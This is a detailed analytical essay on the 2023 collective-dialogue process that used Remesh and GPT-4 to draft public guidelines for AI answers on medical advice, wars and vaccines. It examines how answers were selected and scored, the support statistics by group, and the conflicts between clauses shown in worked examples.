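The participant's rule covers someone deciding whether to get vaccinated, but the clause drops that condition, so it also covers a student writing an essay on the history of smallpox. The clause also omits the advice to consult a professional and adds links and peer-reviewed studies. In logic, one statement entails another only if the second must be true whenever the first is, so this answer doesn't entail the clause. The rating of 0.8 makes sense only as a judgment that the two recommend similar behavior.

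The 0.6 means that Remesh estimated at least 60% of every segment agreed with the participant's conditional answer. Nobody had yet voted on GPT-4's version, which dropped the condition. Dropping it probably did no harm here, since 92% of the final voters supported a similar clause about giving sources and links. It would matter more in a rule about when to refuse a request, because a narrow exception could turn into a general ban.

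GPT-4's ratings can also outweigh the public's votes in the ranking. The chain starts from answers that already ranked near the top, so their bridging agreement probably varies little, while GPT-4's entailment score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose one clause rests on an answer with bridging agreement of 0.70 and GPT-4 rates the support at 0.6, giving a score of 0.42. Another clause rests on an answer with bridging agreement of only 0.55, but GPT-4 rates the support at 0.8, so it scores 0.44 and ranks higher. The score also counts only one answer per clause, so an idea that twenty participants proposed independently gets no more credit than an idea from one.

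Later research gives reason to doubt the matching step as well. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) tested whether standard measures of text similarity can distinguish agreement from shared wording. For each of 875 statements by real participants, a language model wrote one version that kept the opinion but changed the words, and another that reversed the opinion but kept most of the words. A good measure should place the first version closer to the original. The best of four widely used embedding models did so 48% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, and the worst did so only 6% of the time.

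These were deliberately hard cases, and on real statements and votes the same models did somewhat better than chance, at 58% to 65%. Konya and colleagues also used a GPT-4 prompt in the matching, which should have caught many reversals. If one slipped through, GPT-4 would probably have given the pair a low entailment score. A bad match is therefore more likely to move a well-supported clause down the list than to move an unsupported one up.

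It is harder to say how closely GPT-4's ratings match people's. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), people wrote their opinion on an issue and then rated how well a summary of other people's opinions represented it. Language models rated the same summaries against the same opinions. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was at most about 0.35 on this measure, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Each human rating came from only one person, and the noise in individual judgments would lower the correlation even for an excellent model. Comparing one answer with one clause is also easier than judging a summary of many opinions. A current model would be much more likely than GPT-4, a 2023 model, to notice a missing condition. As a safeguard in 2023, the facilitators could read each clause beside its supporting answer.

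### Which views drop out

A minority view can disappear when the software selects answers or when GPT-4 summarizes them. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) studied selection using Remesh data from six questions about protests and the right to assemble, each with between 105 and 307 participants. It tested several rules for picking a small number of answers, including bridging agreement calculated across five political groups from very liberal to very conservative. It then counted the people who agreed with none of the selected answers.

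On the two most divisive questions, picking the most popular answers left about as many people unrepresented as picking at random, or more. The most popular answers tended to resemble one another, so they pleased the same people. Bridging did consistently better than popularity but usually worse than rules designed for proportional representation. The choice of rule mattered less on the other four questions, because even five random answers left fewer than 5% of people without one they agreed with. The researchers found the same patterns in data from an online UK citizens' assembly where everyone's votes were known, so the results don't depend on Remesh's predictions.

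The basic proportional rule works like a share of seats in a parliament. If n people take part and the organizers select k answers, then in any group of at least n/k people who all agree with some answer, at least one person must agree with a selected answer. With 300 people and ten answers, a group of 30 is large enough. If 30 participants all agreed with an answer opposing all restrictions on an assistant, and none of them agreed with any selected answer, the rule would require a change to the selection. Selecting answers by bridging agreement would not require that change.

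This doesn't make proportional selection better for drafting rules. An assistant can't both answer every question and refuse to explain how to make explosives, so if a selection represents both camps, the facilitators still have to resolve the conflict. Proportional selection fits better where the aim is to show people the range of opinion, for example in material for the experts or in the citizens' statement. Konya and colleagues also suggest using different methods for the two purposes, but they would use bridging only to show participants what they have in common and a simple count of approval to decide which clauses go into the policy.

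*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested 18 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on summarizing 1,000 opinions about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI changes people's lives. A scoring model trained on human ratings estimated, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each participant's opinion. For every model, summaries scored lower for participants who said their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The gap was as much as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

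The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content. These came mostly from different people, but they too scored lower on average, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The gap for randomly chosen groups was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the effect is not due to chance. But it is small, and the scoring model is imperfect, with a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings. GPT-4 was not among the 18 models. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative, ranked near the bottom for overall quality, so there is little reason to think GPT-4 would have been fairer to minorities than the models tested.

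In the 2023 process, selecting answers probably removed far more minority opinion than summarizing them did, because GPT-4 received only the highest-ranked answers, which excluded any that one segment strongly opposed. GPT-4 could still lose details within popular answers, such as an unusual reason or the condition in the vaccine example. The drafting prompt included the full answers as well as the summary, so GPT-4 could have restored such details, but in that example it didn't.

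### What the facilitators decided

The GPT-4 chain typically produced 30 to 40 clauses, and the facilitators chose 7 to 15 of them for the first draft. They looked for clauses that were diverse, coherent and well supported by the answers behind them. The justification score ranked the clauses but did not determine which ones they chose.

The facilitators also decided what to teach participants, which questions to ask them, which experts to consult, how to edit the draft after each round of comments and which arguments to include in the citizens' statement. Konya and colleagues write that biased or ignorant facilitators could damage the legitimacy of the process. They propose a detailed guide that leaves less to improvisation, more automation, independent oversight of the facilitators and extensive transparency.

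A fixed guide would make runs more alike, but it would also make the preferences of whoever wrote it permanent. Automation could reduce public trust. According to OpenAI, the team found that the public saw the process as trustworthy and legitimate partly because people, not only AI, made decisions in it, including choosing among AI-drafted clauses. Transparency seems the most promising of the four proposals. If facilitators published the whole ranked list with a reason for each rejection, readers could see which popular ideas had been left out. A stronger test would give two independent teams the same answers and compare their guidelines.

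The method itself also has no procedure for cases where there is no consensus but someone must decide. The ranking always has a top answer, even if only 35% of some segment agrees with it, and the published steps set no minimum level of agreement. According to the paper, organizers could switch to another measure, such as a simple count of approval or a different setting of the general formula. That would produce a decision, but it would no longer rest on common ground, which is the paper's main reason for trusting the result.

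Another limitation is loose wording. The team says that a policy ready for use often needs tighter language than theirs, with clear definitions and careful treatment of unusual cases, and suggests more dialogues on definitions and loopholes. Editing may not remove all the vagueness, because some of it may come from how answers were selected. A vague answer gives every segment less to object to. In the medical run, the first draft mentioned "trusted sources" without defining them. After doctors asked for a definition, the team added a ranked list of source types, and that clause ended with 64% support, close to the lowest in its set. This is only one clause, but it suggests that more precise wording can reduce agreement.

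*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by much the same team, asked roughly 600 members of the public to settle only the objectives for how an assistant should handle mental health requests: outcomes to bring about, outcomes to avoid and values to respect. As before, GPT-4 turned bridging answers into a draft, which went to experts and then to a vote. This time each objective had to meet a minimum of more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every segment. Support for the three sets of objectives was 96% to 98%, compared with 76% for a mental health policy developed with the earlier process. The researchers suspect that people who share a goal often disagree about which rule would achieve it, and that asking only about goals removes this disagreement. Goals are also less specific than rules, which would raise support even if this explanation were wrong.

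The last weak point is the lack of any measure of policy quality. The 2023 paper suggested that GPT-4 could check a policy for contradictions, as it had checked for conflicts with human rights. The paper also suggested comparing how different people interpret the same clause to find ambiguity. In the 2024 project, seven mental health experts helped write the rules and judged whether each would help or hurt each objective. The researchers scored each pair of rule and objective from −1 to 1 by subtracting the share of experts who expected harm from the share who expected help. The average score was 0.35, and every rule's overall score was positive.

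The researchers then had GPT-4o grade 65 chatbot responses against the rules and compared the grades with the experts' ratings of how well the responses served the objectives. The correlation was 0.84. This measures whether the rules do what the public wants, at least in the experts' judgment, but it relies on few responses and on predictions about what helps people. The researchers describe the rules as generally clear but acknowledge that they had no rigorous check on this.

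## The guidelines on medical advice

The final medical guidelines had eleven clauses. In the third dialogue, 75% of participants supported the full set. Based on Konya and colleagues' breakdown, roughly 13% were unsure and 12% opposed it. Support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 81%, and six had less support than the full set. At least 12% of participants must therefore have supported the full set but not its least popular clause.

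### What the clauses ask for

The most popular clause, with 81% support, requires an assistant to always make clear that it isn't a qualified medical professional, that it can make mistakes, and that its information shouldn't replace a consultation. A clause on healthy living, with 80% support, has the assistant give general advice on diet, exercise, stress and sleep, and suggest a professional for anything personal. Basic first-aid suggestions for minor injuries and symptoms had 75% support.

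Three clauses deal with emergencies. If a situation is urgent and life-threatening, the assistant should help the user call emergency services immediately (79%). If it is unclear whether there is an emergency, the assistant should ask at once (67%). After directing the user to emergency services, it may explain urgent treatment such as CPR, provided the user can give it safely and public health authorities have approved the instructions in advance (65%).

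Two more guidelines cover distressing subjects. In a mental health crisis, the assistant should respond with kindness, suggest a counselor, therapist or helpline, and give current contact details (76%). It should not diagnose fatal conditions or suggest that a user may be dying, except when urging someone to call emergency services because their life may be at risk (72%).

The two least popular clauses concern medical information. One says the assistant should answer general medical questions with a range of research-based information and links, but without a diagnosis or treatment advice (63%). The other ranks types of medical evidence by how much the assistant should trust them (64%). The remaining clause says the policy should grow and change as new issues arise and AI improves (74%).

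About 900 people completed the session, so each figure has a margin of error of around three points. The order of the bottom three clauses means little, but the gap between them and the top few is real. Most of the popular clauses have the assistant refer people elsewhere or repeat familiar advice, while the bottom three govern what it may say about medicine itself.

The clause on minor ailments doesn't fit this pattern, because it permits something close to treatment advice and still got 75% support. That makes the 63% for the clause against treatment advice hard to interpret. Some people who withheld support may have wanted the assistant to say more, and others less. The clause also contains several instructions, and a single vote can't show which ones a person disliked.

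The "not a doctor" clause has the same problem, because it combines a disclaimer with a referral, and AI models now treat the two very differently. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) put 500 medical questions to models from 2022 to 2025 and counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional. The rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model in the test, to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

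Chatbots advise users to see a professional far more often than they give a disclaimer. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models on mental health cases and found that 85% of answers advised seeing a professional, while 11% included a disclaimer. An AI judge counted both, and human coders who checked a sample found the referral somewhat less often. When the user described their own symptoms, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models recommended a professional almost every time but gave the disclaimer in at most 1% of answers.

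Whatever OpenAI's current rules say, these models' answers largely provide the referral in the public's favorite clause but not the disclaimer. The 2023 vote offered both together, so we can't tell from it which one voters mainly cared about, or whether they have largely got what they wanted.

### How "trusted sources" became a ranking

In the first draft, the undefined phrase stood in an instruction to "provide potential options based on scientific research from trusted sources". The doctors who objected to it outlined what they called "sort of a scientific hierarchy", and the team added this as a separate clause, almost unchanged:

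1. guidelines from medical societies
2. meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies
3. single randomized controlled trials, which assign treatments by chance
4. observational studies, which record what happens to people without assigning treatments
5. doctors' opinions

The expert step replaced a vague phrase with an instruction that a developer could apply and a reviewer could check, but 36% of the final voters did not support the result. Experts can judge a ranking by whether it leads to better evidence, while members of the public may also care whether they understand it and trust the institutions at the top. A change can therefore improve a policy's quality, in the team's sense, without making it more representative.

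The vote doesn't show that the ranking reduced support, because nobody voted on the same clause with and without the ranking. The clause on sharing research, which still uses the phrase "trusted sources", got no more support, at 63%. But that clause also rules out diagnosis and treatment advice, which may have affected its support.

The data also do not show why people withheld support from the ranking. Some may not have known what a meta-analysis is. Others may have objected to ranking doctors' opinions last, especially in guidelines that repeatedly refer people to doctors. Still others may have distrusted medical societies or wanted to choose their own sources. The second dialogue asked participants about their concerns, but it used a separate sample and an earlier version of the text.

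The same ranking got 73% support in the vaccine run, where the clause also explained that the guidelines are written by medical experts who have reviewed all the research. The explanation may have raised support, but the nine-point difference is weak evidence of that, because the medical run also had lower support for a clause that was nearly identical in all three runs.

Another change to the draft probably matters more to users. The first version had the assistant provide "potential options", which could include treatments. The final clause on sharing research keeps much of that wording, but it has the assistant offer "relevant information" and forbids treatment advice. Konya and colleagues don't say who made that change or why.

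### A user with chest pain

The guidelines are easier to assess with an example. Suppose a user writes that their chest has felt tight since lunch and asks what it could be. The user may be deciding whether to seek care. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

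Most chest pain does not come from the heart. Britain's NHS, on its page *Chest pain*, lists heartburn, a strained muscle, anxiety and a chest infection among the common causes. Even so, the American Heart Association (2021) advises anyone with acute chest pain to call 911 immediately, because the first task is to find or rule out a life-threatening cause.

Some of the clauses are clear. The assistant must say that it isn't a doctor. It can't tell the user that they are having a heart attack or that they only have heartburn, because either would be a diagnosis. If the user adds that they are struggling to breathe and feel faint, the assistant should help them call emergency services.

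The original message doesn't include those details, so the clause on unclear situations applies. The assistant must immediately ask whether the user is in an urgent and life-threatening situation. But the user is asking because they don't know, and if they answer "no," they may be wrong. In the American Heart Association's *New guidelines help doctors diagnose chest pain* (2021), Phillip Levy, a professor of emergency medicine who helped lead the guideline committee, said that people "shouldn't waste time trying to self-diagnose." The assistant would learn more by asking about breathlessness or pain spreading to the arm, which the clause allows but doesn't require.

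The clause addresses a weakness of current models. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on messages from patients, with a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action. When the right step was to ask for more information, the models did so only 33.5% of the time. In one example, a user told ChatGPT-5.5, which had no such instruction, only that they felt dizzy. The reply began with self-care advice, then gave a long list of reasons to call 911, and asked its questions at the end, whereas a reply that followed the medical guidelines would have started with a question.

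For chest pain, however, asking first conflicts with the ranking of sources, which puts medical society guidelines, such as the heart association's, at the top. An assistant that follows the heart association's guideline would tell the user to call 911 now, while one that follows the emergency clause would ask a question and wait for a reply. The medical advice guidelines don't establish which clause takes priority. The ranking is one of the least popular clauses, but here it gives the more cautious answer, though it would also lead to some unnecessary ambulance calls.

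Suppose the user replies that the chest pain probably isn't an emergency. The clause on sharing research lets the assistant provide general information about chest pain, and a list of possible causes seems acceptable. But the user wanted to know which cause was likely in their own case, and telling them that pain after a meal is most likely heartburn comes much closer to a diagnosis. The guidelines don't define the boundary between general information and diagnosis.

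An honest list would have to include heart attacks. This conflicts with the clause against suggesting that a user may be dying, which makes an exception only for emergencies in which the assistant is urging the user to call for help. Read literally, the clause could lead the assistant to omit the most dangerous possibility when it is unsure whether there is an emergency. Even the opening question about a life-threatening situation hints at death before the exception applies. A sensible assistant could avoid both problems by treating any possible emergency as a real one, but then it would have little reason to ask the emergency clause's question.

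The clause on minor ailments is also hard to apply. It lets the assistant suggest ways to ease heartburn, but only if the symptom is neither urgent nor life-threatening. To know that, the assistant would have to make something like the diagnosis that another clause forbids.

If the user does call 911, the clause on urgent treatment may apply. The clause gives CPR as its example, but someone who is well enough to type doesn't need CPR. The clause might also cover advice to take aspirin, but that depends on which health authorities have approved such advice, and the guidelines don't name any authorities.

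All of this assumes that the assistant can recognize an emergency when it has enough information. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found that OpenAI's consumer health tool recommended too low a level of care in 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that this figure comes from only four written cases. They described severe asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and the tool understated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses. The result doesn't give an error rate for chest pain, but it does show that a sound rule beginning "if the situation is urgent" can fail because the model misjudges the situation.

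The process had no dedicated step for testing the clauses together on sample requests to find such conflicts. Expert revision could include automated checks for unusual cases, but testing a few common requests, such as one about chest pain, would have exposed most of these problems before the final vote.

### Who supported the guidelines

The set's bridging support, its lowest support in any segment, was 70%. This was the level among women, Black participants, nonreligious people, and people with a high-school education or less. Support was 80% among men and 81% among people with a college or bachelor's degree.

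The gaps by gender and education are probably too large to be due to chance. Support was 70% among Black participants and 75% among white participants, but this gap is less certain because only about 150 Black participants took part. Support varied less by political affiliation than by gender or education in this run. It was 78% among Democrats, 74% among Republicans and 72% among independents.

These segments overlap, so the four low figures may partly reflect the same people. Konya and colleagues don't break down the results by two traits at once, so they don't show whether women with degrees were also less supportive than men with degrees. They also give segment figures only for the whole set of guidelines, which leaves unclear whether the technical ranking of evidence, for example, put off people with less formal education. Support was higher among people who were excited about AI, which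 affects how far the 75% applies to the country as a whole.

The medical guidelines had the lowest overall support of the three sets, at 75%. The guidelines on wars had 81% and those on vaccines had 78%, even though the team had chosen vaccines as its test of a politically divisive subject.

Medicine itself may not explain the difference. All three sets include a clause about updating the guidelines regularly, which has little to do with medicine, wars or vaccines. It won 74% in the medical run, 92% in the war run and 88% in the vaccine run. OpenAI reported only the average, 85%, so readers can't see the gap. The three samples were nearly identical in age, party, education and attitude to AI, so their makeup probably didn't cause it. Wording is a more likely cause. The medical version describes "a dynamic framework", while the other two use the plainer word "guidelines". If a few words can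 make that much difference, or if something else about the medical session lowered support for all its guidelines, the set's last place is weak evidence of how divided Americans are over medical advice from AI.

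## The guidelines on wars and conflicts

The guidelines on wars and conflicts had 81% support, although they are longer than the medical ones and require more of an assistant. They contain a clause on regular updates and 14 other clauses, which Konya and colleagues sorted into four themes.

| Theme | Clause, in summary | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Information quality | Link to a wide range of sources, encourage users to check them, and remind users that AI makes mistakes | 88% |
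| | Prefer verified facts to opinion and speculation, and point out conflicting evidence | 86% |
| | Give the latest information, and tell users how recent it is and whether it is unverified | 86% |
| | Prefer reputable sources such as Reuters, and avoid social media, opinion sites, web forums and politically affiliated sources | 78% |
| Balanced context | Give an overview with history, varying viewpoints, direct quotes and links, without taking sides | 84% |
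| | Give relevant legal context, with links to state, UN and other international resources | 78% |
| | For historical conflicts, withhold nothing relevant, and put controversial material in context | 77% |
| User wellbeing | Don't reveal information that could put a person involved in a conflict at greater risk | 94% |
| | Direct people in war zones to food, water, shelter and vetted aid groups | 83% |
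| | Keep accounts of death, rape and torture factual and abstract, and show no graphic images | 76% |
| Avoiding escalation | Don't generate material that mimics credible news, evidence, analysis or leaders' statements | 91% |
| | Refuse to help with violence, for example by explaining how to make explosives | 90% |
| | Give no persuasive arguments that justify violence or dehumanize people | 88% |
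| | Decline requests for classified information | 88% |

Five of the six most popular clauses are prohibitions, but in the medical run, the clause that ruled out diagnosis and treatment advice came last. One possible reason is that few people want help making explosives or finding a soldier's address, while many want an answer about their symptoms. The limits on graphic content had the least support, which fits this explanation because they restrict something an ordinary reader may want, an account of what happened.

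The vote also gives a rough upper limit on the size of the small group that, according to OpenAI, opposed any restriction on what an assistant may answer. If its members voted consistently, they were among the roughly one in ten voters who did not support the clause on weapons and explosives.

### Support across groups

Support for the whole set of guidelines was lowest among religious people who aren't Christian, at 75%, and highest among people aged 18 to 24, at 86%. It was 85% among Democrats and 77% among Republicans.

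The 75% is less informative than it looks. Non-Christian religious participants made up about 12% of the sample, or roughly 110 people, so the 75% has a margin of error of about eight points. Two-thirds of them chose "other" as their religion. Fewer than 30 were Jewish or Muslim, far too few to show how either group felt about rules for discussing, say, a war in the Middle East.

The guidelines don't name any current war either. Someone can approve of an assistant that never takes sides and still object when it stays neutral about a war in which they think one side is plainly right. The vote measured support for neutrality in general, which is probably easier to give than support for neutrality about a particular war.

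### What the experts may have added

Some of the wording suggests the influence of the UN personnel among the experts. Under the legal clause, an assistant should link to UN resources and explain the obligations of "the user's member state", where most Americans would write "country". The clause on aid calls for "well-vetted" local groups and a warning that the information may soon be out of date. Both precautions would come naturally to someone with field experience.

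It is only an inference that the UN personnel wrote these passages. Members of the team could have supplied the same language, since Konya and Irwin both worked with the UN. In *Deliberative Technology*, Schirch (2024) describes a February 2023 conference she helped organize, where Konya appeared alongside Daanish Masood of the UN. GPT-4 could also have produced the phrase. The aid clause contains both "organizations" and "organisations", which suggests that more than one person worked on it and that one of them was used to British spelling. That person could have been Irwin, who works at a British university, rather than an outside expert.

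Konya and colleagues print an expert's comment next to the resulting clause only for the medical run. Comparing the drafts from before and after the expert step would show whether expert comments also changed the guidelines on wars and conflicts.

"Member state" is a poor term for guidelines about conflict because Taiwan and Kosovo are not UN members, and people who live there are especially likely to ask about disputes over statehood.

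### A student asks about a massacre

Suppose a history student asks for a full account of the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers in 1968. The assistant should withhold nothing relevant under the clause on education, but under the clause on graphic content it should keep its account of killing and rape "high-level, factual, and abstract" and avoid specific, horrific details.

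The assistant can give most of the answer without difficulty, including the date, estimates of the number of dead, the fact that soldiers raped women and girls, and the history of the cover-up and the trials. The clause on graphic content begins with its own rule against withholding verified information and allows links to photographs if they come with a warning.

The difficulty is that some specific, horrific details are also evidence. Soldiers forced villagers into an irrigation ditch and shot them there, and those killings were central to the murder conviction of Lieutenant William Calley. The ditch shows that the victims were under the soldiers' control and did not die in crossfire. An assistant that keeps to a high-level, abstract account would leave out the ditch and so withhold something relevant.

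A developer could get around this by treating "avoid" as weaker than "never", so that the assistant may include a disturbing detail when the student needs it. The guidelines include no test for when a student needs one. Erring on the side of caution also has a drawback, because a student who gets a sanitized history from an assistant loses access to information. ISD (2026), an organization that studies extremism and disinformation, warns of a related problem on online platforms, where over-zealous suppression of users' conflict-related posts threatens legitimate free expression.

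Two of the more popular clauses also cause problems here. Calley said that he had been following orders. The assistant can report this defense and explain why the court rejected it without making a persuasive argument for violence. But if the student has to play Calley's lawyer in a classroom trial, the assignment requires a persuasive argument, and the clause forbids it even for users who ask.

Under the privacy clause, an assistant should not reveal facts, including military service history, that could increase someone's risk of harm. Naming a living veteran who took part in the massacre would reveal that history. The added risk may be tiny if the name has been in public records for decades, but the clause doesn't distinguish between small and large risks.

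It also bars the assistant, in general, from sharing any personal information "without clear and unambiguous user consent". In this example the user is the student and the information is about the veteran, so the clause, read literally, would let the student consent on the veteran's behalf. The drafters presumably meant the consent of the person the information is about. The clause had 94% support, the highest in the set, so high approval doesn't show that a clause is well worded.

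### A news-style analysis of a current war

Several clauses cover how the assistant should respond when a user asks for, say, a 600-word newspaper-style analysis of the past week's fighting in a current war. It should draw on reputable news agencies, give the latest verified facts, explain the history, quote different sides directly and link to its sources.

But the assistant also must not generate text about conflicts that mimics "the appearance of credible news, evidence, analysis, or statements by world leaders". The more closely it follows the clauses on information quality and balance, the more its answer will look like credible analysis.

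The conflict depends on what "mimic" means. Read narrowly, it means passing something off as real, such as an invented Reuters report or a fake speech by a president. The assistant can then write the article if it makes clear that an AI wrote it. The clause's title, "Do not produce misinformation", supports this reading. Read broadly, "mimic" means resemble, and the assistant must refuse the newspaper style even if every fact is correct. The text of the clause supports this reading, because it bans material for how it looks and doesn't mention whether it is false. Two developers could therefore follow the same clause and build assistants that behave differently, one writing the article and the other refusing.

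A narrower rule could ban material likely to make readers believe it came from a real news organization, witness or leader. This would still rule out the fake Reuters report but allow a labeled summary.

The clauses on sources and balance also conflict. The assistant should present varying viewpoints with direct quotes, but it should avoid politically affiliated sources. In a war, the main viewpoints include those of the governments and armed groups fighting it, all of which are politically affiliated. Quoting them through Reuters would satisfy both clauses, but linking to a ministry's own statement might not, even though a reader could check it more easily.

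The request for analysis is hard to reconcile with the clause on facts, under which the assistant should avoid assumptions and speculation. Readers of a war analysis usually want to know what may happen next, and any forecast requires assumptions.

### Why separate votes miss the conflicts

Differences between groups, such as historians and worried parents, can't entirely explain the conflicting clauses, because many participants supported both clauses in a pair. Since 77% supported the clause on withholding nothing and 76% supported the clause on graphic content, at least 53% must have supported both. The clauses on balanced overviews and on mimicking credible analysis had 84% and 91% support, so at least 75% must have supported both.

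Participants who approved of both clauses weren't necessarily being inconsistent. Someone reading the education clause probably pictures a student who can't get a straight answer, and someone reading the graphic-content clause probably pictures a user confronted with gore. Each clause is sensible in the case it brings to mind. Participants voted on each clause and then on the whole set, but no question covered what an assistant should do when two clauses apply to the same request. The votes therefore leave that open, however high the approval for either clause.

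Professional drafters have the same problem. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, searched for contradictions in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. They counted two rules as inconsistent only if they had the same level of authority and there was a realistic situation in which no response could satisfy both, even when read in context. A language model flagged 13 possible conflicts among 405 rules, and the researchers confirmed five by hand.

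In one of the five, a user supplies code that contains a syntax error and asks the assistant to add comments and return only the code. The rule that the assistant must leave everything else in the user's text unchanged then conflicts with the rule that code meant for use must run without syntax errors.

By that strict standard, the conflicts in the war guidelines are partly matters of interpretation. If "mimic" means "counterfeit", the news-style article is allowed. If an abstract description doesn't count as withholding information, the student's account can satisfy both clauses. The war guidelines mostly lack the surrounding text that would settle such questions. The Model Spec ranks its sections by authority, so a higher rule overrides a lower one, and it includes exceptions and worked examples. Xie and colleagues point out that this material often resolves what looks like a contradiction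 when the rules are read alone. The war guidelines have a few exceptions, but no ranking or worked examples.

Adding more text to the guidelines would help only up to a point. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated requests that forced a choice between two worthwhile values and collected answers from OpenAI's models. They gave three leading AI models the complete Model Spec and asked them to judge whether each answer complied. Any two of the judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and much of their disagreement came from reading the same principles differently. The requests were deliberately difficult, so agreement on everyday requests would probably be higher. Still, judges who disagree about a long and detailed document would be unlikely to agree more often about a phrase like "high-level, factual,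 and abstract" with no examples.

The war guidelines have 14 clauses, which make 91 pairs, few enough to check by hand. The 405 rules in the Model Spec make more than 80,000 pairs. The facilitators could have looked for a difficult request for each pair of clauses and taken the worst cases to the second dialogue. The team's human-rights check didn't compare the clauses with one another.

Konya and colleagues describe all three sets of guidelines as closer to "human-readable guidelines than intricate technical policies", and they suggest using them as a basis for more complex policies. They say such policies often need "tighter" language. But whoever writes that language must decide whether the student learns about the ditch and whether the user gets the article, and the public has not voted on either.

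## The guidelines on vaccine information

The team chose vaccine information because it expected people to disagree about the topic. At OpenAI's demonstration day in September 2023, the team presented guidelines that had at least 70% support in every segment. It said it didn't know how much of that support was due to the process, because the issue might not have divided the political parties in the first place. It planned to use the process on "maximally contentious" issues next.

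The vaccine guidelines had 78% support overall and at least 72% in each group of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Konya and colleagues took this as a sign that the process can bridge divides even on contentious issues. Noesi (2024) called the result "Astounding!" in *The Future of Policy Making*, a post on Remesh's company blog. How impressive it is depends on which questions the clauses settle and how much Americans disagreed about them beforehand.

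### Twelve clauses

| Clause, in summary | Support |
|---|---|
| Make clear that the AI isn't human and can't reliably give personal medical advice or make decisions for the user | 95% |
| Always suggest consulting a medical professional | 94% |
| Name the sources of information, with links | 92% |
| Avoid potentially misleading material, such as laypeople's opinions, drug advertisements and medical information without peer review | 89% |
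| Update the guidelines regularly | 88% |
| Answer questions about vaccine safety objectively, with data from trusted sources, and recommend professional advice | 86% |
| Explain vaccine research, trials and approval, and how vaccines that reach the public have met safety and efficacy standards | 83% |
| Prefer medical journals where they contradict drug companies | 77% |
| Refer people to local medical resources where possible | 77% |
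| Use trusted sources, ranked from medical society guidelines down to doctors' opinions | 73% |
| Use trusted sources for related questions, such as the effect of diet or exercise on how well a vaccine works | 68% |
| When medical consensus is absent, give a range of evidence without claiming a definitive answer | 64% |

The figure of 95% support for the clause on AI's limitations is inferred from a reported range. Konya and colleagues report that support for individual clauses across the three sets of guidelines ranged from 63% to 95%, and no other clause got more than 94%.

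The two most popular clauses separate the disclaimer from the referral to a professional, whereas the medical run had combined them. At least 89% of participants must have supported both clauses. AI models have since mostly dropped the disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues argue that omitting it becomes more dangerous as models sound more fluent and confident, because users may mistake the answers for expert guidance.

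The clause on limitations also depends on AI being unreliable at personal advice, which could change. That premise still had some support in 2025, when *Changing COVID-19 Booster Policies and Florida’s Decision to End Vaccine Mandates*, from the health policy research organization KFF, described research in which chatbots gave generally sound advice but struggled with personalized recommendations. If models become reliable at personal advice, the clause will require them to tell users something false until someone updates it.

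### Support by party

The parties differed more over the vaccine guidelines than over the other two sets.

| Guidelines | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 78% | 72% | 74% | 4 points |
| Wars and conflicts | 85% | 79% | 77% | 8 points |
| Vaccine information | 87% | 76% | 72% | 15 points |

Roughly 315 Democrats and 250 Republicans completed the final vaccine session, so the 15-point gap between the parties has a margin of error of about seven points and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that vaccines divided the parties more than wars did is weaker, because the two gaps differ by seven points, with a margin of error of about nine. The evidence that vaccines divided them more than medical advice did is somewhat stronger.

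Republicans supported the vaccine guidelines almost as much as the medical ones. The partisan gap differed between the two sets mostly because Democrats' support was nine points higher for the vaccine guidelines. Republicans account for more of the difference between the vaccine and war gaps, since their support was five points lower for the vaccine guidelines than for the war ones.

Support for the vaccine guidelines differed most by party. Republicans were the least favorable segment at 72%, but people aged 35 to 44 were close to them at 73%, so ignoring party would have raised the set's bridging support by only one point, from 72% to 73%. Black participants, who were among the least favorable groups in the medical run, gave the vaccine guidelines 86% support.

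### What 72% of Republicans agreed to

About seven in ten Republican participants supported the guidelines as a whole after voting on each clause. They may still have disliked some clauses, but the paper doesn't break down clause support by party.

Arithmetic can fill in part of the picture. Republicans made up 28% of the sample. If S is a clause's overall support in percent, and everyone who withheld support was a Republican, then the share of Republicans who supported it was

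(28 − (100 − S)) / 28

This figure is a minimum, and the true one was almost certainly higher. For the clause on consulting a professional, S is 94, so at least 79% of Republicans supported it. The minimum is 71% for the clause on naming sources and 61% for the one on avoiding misleading material. So there was certainly agreement across parties on these clauses, at least within the sample.

The same calculation gives a minimum of 39% for explaining how vaccines are tested and approved, and 18% for preferring journals to drug companies. It gives no minimum for the clause on lack of consensus, where even the direction of a party split is unclear. Its 64% could come from 75% of Democrats, 64% of independents and 52% of Republicans, or from 53% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 75% of Republicans. The second pattern is plausible because the clause includes respect for "user autonomy" and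 journals "from different perspectives", which may appeal to people who doubt official advice.

Party affiliation is also an imperfect stand-in for views on vaccines. In 2025, Harvard's school of public health and the de Beaumont Foundation asked Americans whether parents should have to vaccinate their children against preventable diseases before the children can attend school. According to the news site The 19th, 79% said yes, including 90% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans.

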